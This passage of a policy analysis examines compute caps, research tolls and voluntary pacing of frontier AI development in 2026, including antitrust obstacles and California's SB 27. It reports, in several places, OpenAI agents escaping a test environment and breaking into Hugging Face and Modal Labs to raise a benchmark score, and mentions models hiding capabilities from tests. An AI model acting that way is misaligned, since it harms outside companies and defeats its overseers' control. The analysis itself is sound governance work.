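The choice of conversion rate can change the measured share of compute spent on research, because chips differ in more than one way. Suppose a developer has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and uses 30 of the new ones for capability research. If a new chip counts as four old ones because it does four times as many operations, research takes 24% of the company's compute. If a new chip counts as only two old ones because it moves data twice as fast, the share falls to 20%, though the research hasn't changed. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a California bill that would let each developer choose its own method. A regulator would do better to set one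 conversion table for everyone.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capability work as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, training, preparing data, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly would count all of a project's own compute, including abandoned attempts, but leave out the compute used to create open resources that already existed and any activity done only to reduce risks to society. The company would also report idle chips, such as spares and new racks that it hasn't started using.

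It might publish the results every two weeks. Each report would give the share of compute in each category, the chip conversion rates, the method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

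This sample would be good for catching large errors. If a fifth of the compute in that class actually went to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 projects came from that fifth would be about 0.1%. If only a twentieth did, the chance would be 21%, though more reports would soon lower it. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest.

An independent auditor would check each report. Lifland wants the auditor to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and to make sure that the company has no others. A perfect record of one data centre is little use if the company does its research in another. Dean and Larsen want the reports to become part of companies' financial disclosures, or of some other regime with real legal liability, so that executives have a strong reason to get them right.

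Companies would also have strong reasons to misreport once the figures limited their research. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure could withstand that pressure, so their estimated error of 6% of all compute assumes stricter auditing. An error that large would let a developer under a 15% cap use 21% for capability research, which would cut the delay in Gan's model from 9.3 months to 7.0.

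A tax on research compute would require the same measurement as a cap. The tax office would have to know how many chip-hours a company used for capability research, and the company could save money by labelling them as something else. Only a tax on all compute could avoid this classification, since the tax office would need to know only how much compute the company had. Disclosure of how companies use their compute is therefore a sensible first step for a government that hasn't decided between a cap and a tax.

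### Who should give up compute for safety research

The share limits above take compute for safety mainly from capability research. A regulator could instead take it from the compute used to serve customers, and Gan compares the two approaches.

In Gan's model, a single lab starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay stands in for a rival that could overtake the lab.

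Danger comes both from each month that a capable model is in use and from each step up in capability. Adding up the danger over the whole takeoff gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the share of compute spent on safety, the lab learns at a speed of

y = ½ + ½√(s/5%)

relative to its starting speed. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, the most that customers can fund at a constant rate within the limit, makes learning 36% faster. After 18 months, knowledge has reduced the danger at that point to 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge, compared with 21% without the extra compute.

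At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The constant 14.8% share lowers it to 58%, and moving the safety work earlier lowers it to 51%. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research takes more than a third of all compute at first and returns to 5% once the lab is halfway to the final level of capability. What the lab learns early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

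Capability research gets 50% of compute throughout this schedule, so the fall from 75% to 51% comes entirely from more safety research, not from a slowdown. The fall is therefore better evidence for a minimum safety share than for a toll.

Taking the compute from capability research rather than from customers also slows the takeoff, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the baseline, each unit taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can use its chips to serve them.

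Whether customers are the better source of compute depends on how many of the freed chips they can use. In the baseline, they are the better source if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the lab's compute. Below that, capability research should give up some compute too. Customers would end up with 95% if they could use all the freed chips, which is above the threshold, and would stay at 45% if they could use none, which is below it.

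If capability research starts with a large enough share of compute, extra safety compute should come from it rather than from customers, because each unit taken then causes less delay. Above 64%, this holds however many chips customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the extra compute should come from capability research, though the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use. OpenAI spent about half its compute on R&D in 2025, which would favor taking it from customers. The compute should also come from capability research if the regulator is willing to let customers lose more than about 30% of their services.

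The fall to 51% depends heavily on the inputs. The 75% risk at full speed is a judgement Gan takes from AI Futures Project. The usefulness of safety research is set so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, which fits another of the group's judgements. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, the same approach would lower it to 14%. The total danger H falls by about half in both cases, which is probably a better summary of the result than a fall of 24 percentage points.

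The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because the final AI is still under control and can help align its successors. In one test where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is over 99% even with a constant extra share of compute for safety. The 51% is therefore little reassurance if this assumption is wrong.

### Payment in kind and payment in money

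Gan's model has no prices, so it gives no estimate of what a share limit would cost a developer in dollars. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, each costing $1 billion a year, and uses 60 for capability research, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. At that split, one more unit is worth $1.5 billion a year, whether it goes to research or to customers. Each unit moved to customers earns $20 million less than the one before, because the developer has to lower its prices to sell more. Each unit taken from research costs $40 million more than the one before, because the developer gives up its least valuable projects first.

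Under a 15% cap, the developer moves 45 units of compute from research to customers. It loses research it values at $108 billion and gains $47 billion in revenue, so the cap costs it about $61 billion. A toll of $2.7 billion on each unit of capability research would lead to the same split, but the developer would also pay $40.5 billion on the 15 units it still used for research, bringing its total cost to about $101 billion.

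| | Capability research | Customers | Safety | Cost to the developer | Paid to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% cap | 15 | 75 | 10 | $61 billion | 0 |
| Money toll | 15 | 75 | 10 | $101 billion | $40.5 billion |
| August 2026 minimums | 5 | 70 | 25 | $99 billion | 0 |

The cap and the money toll slow research equally, so a developer should prefer the cap. A government could make the money toll as acceptable by exempting the first 15 units, but it would then collect nothing. The toll is also more vulnerable to inaccurate accounts in one respect, because the developer could avoid paying about $16 billion a year by passing off 6 units of research as something else.

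The August minimums cost nearly as much as the money toll, mostly because they cut capability research to 5 units. About $8 billion of the cost comes from requiring 15 more units of safety research, which the developer could otherwise have used to serve customers.

The extra revenue from customers is the least certain part of this. Gan cites research which found that a 10% drop in the price of tokens increases their use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so a company that cuts its prices to sell more would gain very little revenue. But Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, in which case it could sell more without lowering prices. If several developers moved chips to customers at once, prices would probably fall further than in the example.

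Over a longer period, the developer can also buy more chips. Under a 15% cap, adding one unit of research compute requires 6.7 more units of compute in total, 5.7 of which must be used for something other than research. If each of those 5.7 units costs $1 billion and earns $0.6 billion, the developer loses about $2.3 billion on them, not much less than the $2.7 billion toll. But if they earn more than they cost, the developer can expand its research and also profit from the other chips. A share limit therefore restrains a developer least when customers want all the AI it can sell them. The regulator could lower the share as the developer grew, or add a fixed cap on its research compute.

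## The voluntary slowdown that AI companies discussed in 2026

No government yet charges developers for frontier research, so any slowdown in 2026 had to come from the companies. Their leaders were far more willing to endorse a slower pace than to commit to one.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to work out how the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" through technology and regulation. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and a later count reached 1,386.

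Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories want the option to slow down later and are not asking any company to slow down now. They explain that no company has slowed down alone because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to.

The 20 people listed first include two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They also include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They do not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, or Elon Musk or anyone else from xAI.

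Those who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Signing also didn't commit a signatory's employer. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, commenting that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", but seven weeks later Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown altogether.

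Anthropic had already gone further than the statement. In June it supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) reported. This condition is a participation threshold, which means that the agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined, so Anthropic could support a pause without having to stop anything until the other labs agreed to stop too.

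### The legislators' pacing framework

On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier labs to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it.

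The five lawmakers had sponsored AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, links their call for a pact to reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The call also came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy.

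The legislators said that the framework should last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. They left the terms to the labs and did not say how to measure this progress, what the labs should limit, or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement. The framework does not yet have the base, rate or collector that a toll needs. The legislators also said that it should not replace state, federal or international action.

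The proposal may also conflict with antitrust law, because the legislators asked competitors to agree to release better products more slowly. A statement from five state legislators can't protect the companies from a federal lawsuit.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

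He thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that current models provide plenty of evidence. This is close to felipecalerof's argument about critical windows, that delay is most valuable when models are nearly dangerous. Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

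His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step does not directly slow development, though any speed limit would need someone to verify it. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step raise legal problems and need government support.

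Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This seems right, since an evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can embarrass the company but can't fine it or stop a training run. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO.

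### Agreement within nine hours

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis agreed publicly the same day. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

None of these replies included a date, a quantity or a penalty. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

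Zuckerberg disagreed. He argued that the market and the threat of legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful, since "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He did not oppose every delay. Meta had held back its Muse models (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026), and he thought other firms could also pause over safety concerns (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

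Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers notice. A customer will drop an agent that ignores instructions, but the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's internal testing and hurt an outside company. Liability covers harm to outsiders only up to what the responsible company can pay, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed that. The Pigouvian case for a toll rests on these same external costs.

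Meta released new Muse models in October. Forlini (2026) argues in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the release ended any hope of pacing, because a joint effort fails if one party won't comply. That may be too strong. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model capability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, though it did not score Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. If Meta is well behind, the leaders could slow down somewhat before it caught up, but not for long.

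By early December, the positions of the five best-resourced developers were as follows.

| Company | Its leader's view of a joint slowdown | What it promised or did on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed one | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait, a training delay and a pause in general releases |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators and several pauses in training |
| Google | Agreed | No commitment reported |
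| xAI | Agreed | No commitment reported |
| Meta | Rejected it | Delayed Muse for months, by its own account |

### Anthropic's wait and its delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He also described the actions Anthropic was already taking, which he called "first steps" that it hoped to formalize over time.

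The speed limit is a deployment lag, or waiting period. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is adopting 14, which it may increase. Reuters sees the gap as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

The wait starts after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, and Anthropic describes the wait as experimental.

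A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime. Suppose that a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. In each day of waiting, the company does 1/s of the research it would have done with the new model. A wait of w days therefore costs

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

for each new model, provided that the next one doesn't arrive before the wait ends. The speed-ups below are invented.

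| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each new model speeds up research by 30%, 14-day waits on four successive models would put the company about 13 days behind, and 90-day waits would put it about 83 days behind. The waits delay the company more as models contribute more to research, which suits a rule meant to stop runaway self-improvement, but they do little while models contribute little. The wait isn't strictly a toll, because the company keeps all its chips running and pays nothing.

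Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

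The six-week delay is also substantial compared with the taxes discussed earlier. If Anthropic's compute grows as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year, a tax of about 17% would be needed to set it back six weeks. That tax would take nearly $1.5 billion out of a quarterly budget of nearly $10 billion. But starting pretraining late doesn't delay everything else. Researchers can continue their experiments, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work, including capability research unless the company rules that out. The company may therefore make up some of the six weeks once the run begins, perhaps because the run is better designed.

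Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Other news may explain the rise, but it is at least weak evidence that a company can announce a modest delay without a large fall in its share price.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't by itself slow research, because the company can still use them internally once the 14 days are over. Share limits like those of AI Futures Project instead push companies towards serving customers.

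Amodei hopes that rivals will copy these measures in what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI's promise on evaluators fits this account, though public pressure after the Hugging Face attack could also explain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes others to race towards superintelligence too. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the practices at the "top" are badly inadequate.

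### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work mostly in response to failures. On 21 July, it disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

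In the next and best documented pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains these models without a live internet connection, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review also acts as a deployment lag, but its length depends on what the reviewers find.

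The September pause lasted 11 days, less than half the delay that a 10% tax on OpenAI's compute would cause by the simple formula. Unlike a toll, a pause after an accident slows a company only when its containment fails and somebody notices. This gives the company a reason to prevent escapes, which is valuable, but no reason to do less research if nothing has gone wrong.

According to Nolan, OpenAI had also pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it could build better controls. GPT-6 Astra reached that tier for cybersecurity in September. OpenAI could decide for itself whether its controls were good enough, as a company can with any voluntary pledge that has no outside judge.

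### When a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law

Each of these delays was a single company's decision. This matters legally in the United States because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic may postpone its own training run for as long as it likes. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would start a run before January, that could violate Section 1, because two rivals would be agreeing to delay better products.

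Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they ask whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A joint slowdown could fall under either approach, depending on its terms.

An agreement to pay a toll would face the same problem. Suppose five developers each promised to put $1 into a safety fund for every chip-hour of capability research. The payment would raise all their costs at once, and each would do less research knowing that the others were doing less too. A joint promise to keep a fifth of their chips away from research would restrict it even more directly. Having a good purpose might not be enough to protect either agreement.

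The main obstacle is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who argued that racing is dangerous would be making much the same defence.

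The companies would face less risk if they cooperated in ways that help customers choose. A common test that let buyers compare how well models resist misuse could strengthen competition over safety. Sharing a method for securing model weights would also be fairly easy to defend. The risk is highest for the terms that would do most to slow frontier development, such as a shared start date or a shared cap on research compute.

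Developers have several possible ways around the problem:

- They may jointly ask the government for a law. The Supreme Court protects this even when the law would restrict competition, so the July statement is on firm ground.
- They may obey a law that requires them to slow down, because compliance isn't an agreement among themselves.
- They may ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. In these, the agency says whether it would currently expect to challenge a plan. Neither prevents private lawsuits.
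- They may register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages. But the Act generally doesn't cover promises to restrict research outside the venture, which is what a slowdown would need.
- The president may sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits.
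- Congress may pass an exemption.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned that regulators should not trade competition against safety at all. A third thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, since the major developers had shown that their incentives don't lead them to remove the risks themselves.

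### A lawsuit, and requests for an exemption

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, largely through the public exchange of 12 September. They claim that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

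They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But they object that the companies replaced individual responsibility with collective restraint.

The evidence described so far looks weak. Courts usually want proof of an actual agreement, and general statements that progress should be slower don't specify what each company will do. But the suit would be stronger if the companies followed the legislators' advice and wrote down a schedule. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a small loss per subscriber could add up to large damages.

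Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Both can be right, since some safety work is already lawful. But a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover a limit that the companies agreed to during them, and an informal agency waiver would not stop subscribers from suing.

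The industry's request seems to have been wider than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline suggests that the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

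The suspicion has some basis, because a permanent exemption could let the leading companies agree on rules that suit them and that newcomers would struggle to meet. A narrower exemption could cover a single published agreement, set an expiry date, require government observers and bar discussion of prices or customers. As of early December, no public report showed that the companies had received either kind of exemption or clearance.

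### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked through much of this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would stop certain work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place.

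Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pauses |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to other developers | The legislators' proposed framework |
| Shared auditor | A promise to stop if any participant's model fails the auditor's tests | Embedded evaluators, but without that promise |
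| Legal duty | The law requires tests and a pause | Amodei's proposals for legislation |

They thought the idea was promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. This obstacle is greatest for the second and third versions, in which developers make promises to one another. The first version avoids it because each developer decides alone, and the fourth because the government decides. This may help explain why the companies acted alone in 2026 and asked the US government for the rest.

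None of the companies adopted the most distinctive part of the 2023 scheme, in which one developer's failure stops the others. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Under a coordinated pause, Anthropic would have stopped related work in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped. Instead, it postponed a training run four months later and presented the decision as its own.

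A pause of this kind also differs from a toll in when it applies. Developers give up nothing until a test reveals a danger, and then they stop the affected work completely. A toll applies all the time, so it doesn't rely on tests that a model might pass by hiding what it can do. But it burdens a harmless project as much as a dangerous one of the same size.

### Would any company accept a toll?

No frontier developer has publicly offered to accept a toll, either as a charge on its research or as a fixed share of compute withheld from that research. The revenue tax that Amodei has suggested would not apply to research. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have given up only time, in amounts that they chose and can change.

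The record nevertheless suggests that some of them might tolerate a toll that also applied to their rivals. Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but recommends 60 to 90 days as a general rule, so it appears willing to accept a wait about five times as long if its rivals face it too. Amodei would also let the law block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company that accepts this can't easily object in principle to a compulsory toll on everyone, though it could still object to the rate, the paperwork or the payment itself. It would probably accept a share limit more readily than a tax, since the limit would cost it less.

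OpenAI's position is less clear. It supports mandatory national safety requirements, and Altman has told White House officials that development needs to slow as models improve, but neither shows how much research the company would give up. Google and xAI have given even less indication of their positions. Meta would presumably resist, since ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that safety is up to each company.

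A company could show that it was serious by naming a figure, such as 20% of its research compute, that it would give up if its main rivals did the same. But if it made that offer to the rivals, regulators could treat it as an invitation to collude, even if nobody accepted. It could safely make the same offer to Congress by supporting a bill that set the figure for everyone.

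## Bills that would make a slowdown compulsory in the United States

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and impose a deployment lag on their new models. Neither house has voted on the bill, which does not yet specify the size of the share or the length of the lag.

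### What SB 27 would require

The limits would apply to any "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this means a company that has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and has spent over $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay. From 1 April 2027, such a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier R&D, which includes training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The length of the delay would depend on that percentage. In Gan's model of research speed, a 33% cap causes a delay of about four months, and a 15% cap causes a delay of about nine months.

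The lag would start on the same date. For a set period after a developer last changed a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), it could train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety and security work. But it could not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use the model's output to make important improvements to its architectures or training methods. Each change to the weights would restart the period, so a company that updates its model every week would presumably have to keep one copy unchanged until the period ended for that copy. Lifland and colleagues like the definition but worry that it is too vague to enforce.

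In July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, would gain the power to restrict progress in other ways or to set a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. In *RTFB*, a review of the California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability.

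Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, R&D and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The reports would include the results of employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

The AI Futures Project, which published the analysis by Lifland and colleagues, is not neutral on the bill. It advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and had recommended both caps and lags in August. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, but they list many faults in it and call a delay of about a year "quite optimistic".

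### Ways around the limits

They worry most that the cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with smaller models. A developer with 1 million H100s running at 30% of their top speed could train a model at that threshold in about nine hours, so it could produce new ones constantly.

It is less clear whether such small models would be good enough. Lifland and colleagues think that a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow, which requires very fast algorithmic progress. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as in the research cited earlier, it would take about five years before a new model trained with 10^25 operations could match an older one trained with 10^27. But progress may be much faster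 now, and developers can train small models on the output of large ones. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would be safer than relying on algorithms to improve that slowly.

The exemption also affects which companies the bill covers. Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might escape the cap altogether by moving enough of its research to smaller models.

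Outsourcing is another way around the bill. A start-up could buy access to a developer's newest model and immediately use it for AI research, without using up any of the developer's allowance. The results might then reach the developer. felipecalerof's design partly addresses this by counting purchased AI services that benefit a company's R&D.

Even a company that did none of this could misreport its compute. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. That delay would matter a great deal if the forecasts behind the bill are right. One of the analysis's contributors thinks there is about an even chance that AI will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect this later in 2027.

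### AB 1 and the emergency powers

A companion bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act, could supply some of the missing oversight. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the same day as SB 27, and it would strengthen SB 53, the AI transparency law that California passed in 2025. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers and require those developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. As Mowshowitz explains, it also adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with less and less human help, to the catastrophic risks in the existing law.

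Cal OES could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Like a coordinated pause, this power would place no burden on a developer until an emergency. The evaluators would probably help a toll more than the orders would. If they had access to compute records, they could check SB 27's reports before independent verification became compulsory.

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Another, SB 11, would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 27 may look moderate by comparison, which could help it pass.

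### When a fine works as a toll

If a company gains more from breaking a limit than it loses in fines, it can pay the fines and carry on, much as it would with a tax.

SB 27's fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Anthropic spent over $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would add less than 1% to its costs. If the company paid the fine from a compute budget that grows fourfold a year, the fine would delay it by two or three days.

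Whether the fine deters anyone will therefore depend on the revenue percentage. The developer in the earlier example of a 15% cap has 100 units of compute and would like to use 60 for capability research. Obeying the cap costs it about $61 billion a year. If its annual revenue is $50 billion (another invented figure) and it is certain to be fined for every day it breaks the cap, it would respond as follows.

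| Fine | Research compute | Fines paid in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | 60 units | $0.4 billion |
| 0.1% of annual revenue a day | 60 units | $18 billion |
| 0.4% of annual revenue a day | 15 units | 0 |
| $1.2 billion a year for each unit over the cap | 40 units | $30 billion |

A fixed daily fine makes a poor toll, because a company that slightly exceeds the cap owes as much as one that ignores it. The developer either obeys the cap or returns to 60 units. A fine on each excess unit works much better. At $1.2 billion a unit, it brings research down to 40 units, whereas a fixed fine that raised the same $30 billion would leave it at 60. SB 27's figures are maximums, so a judge could make the fine proportional to the excess, but writing that into the bill would be more reliable.

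The fine also has to be larger if the developer might not have to pay it. If the chance of paying were one in four, the fine would need to exceed 1.3% of the developer's annual revenue per day to deter it. Over a year, that adds up to nearly five times its annual revenue, which the developer could challenge under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Better verification would let the state deter violations with smaller fines that are easier to defend in court.

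Courts could also order a company to obey the cap. The bill has no criminal penalties, but a company that defied such an order would be in contempt of court, which is much more serious than paying a fine. The fine would therefore work as a toll mainly until a court ordered the company to comply. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and a company could do a lot of research while the lawsuit went on. Attorney General Bonta has at least shown that he is willing to sue. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that he recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

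### Taxes, fees and fines in California

California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for any bill that raises a tax, which means 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. An ordinary bill needs 21 senators and 41 Assembly members. A cap on research compute would be an ordinary bill, so it would need fewer votes than a tax on research compute, even if the two slowed research equally.

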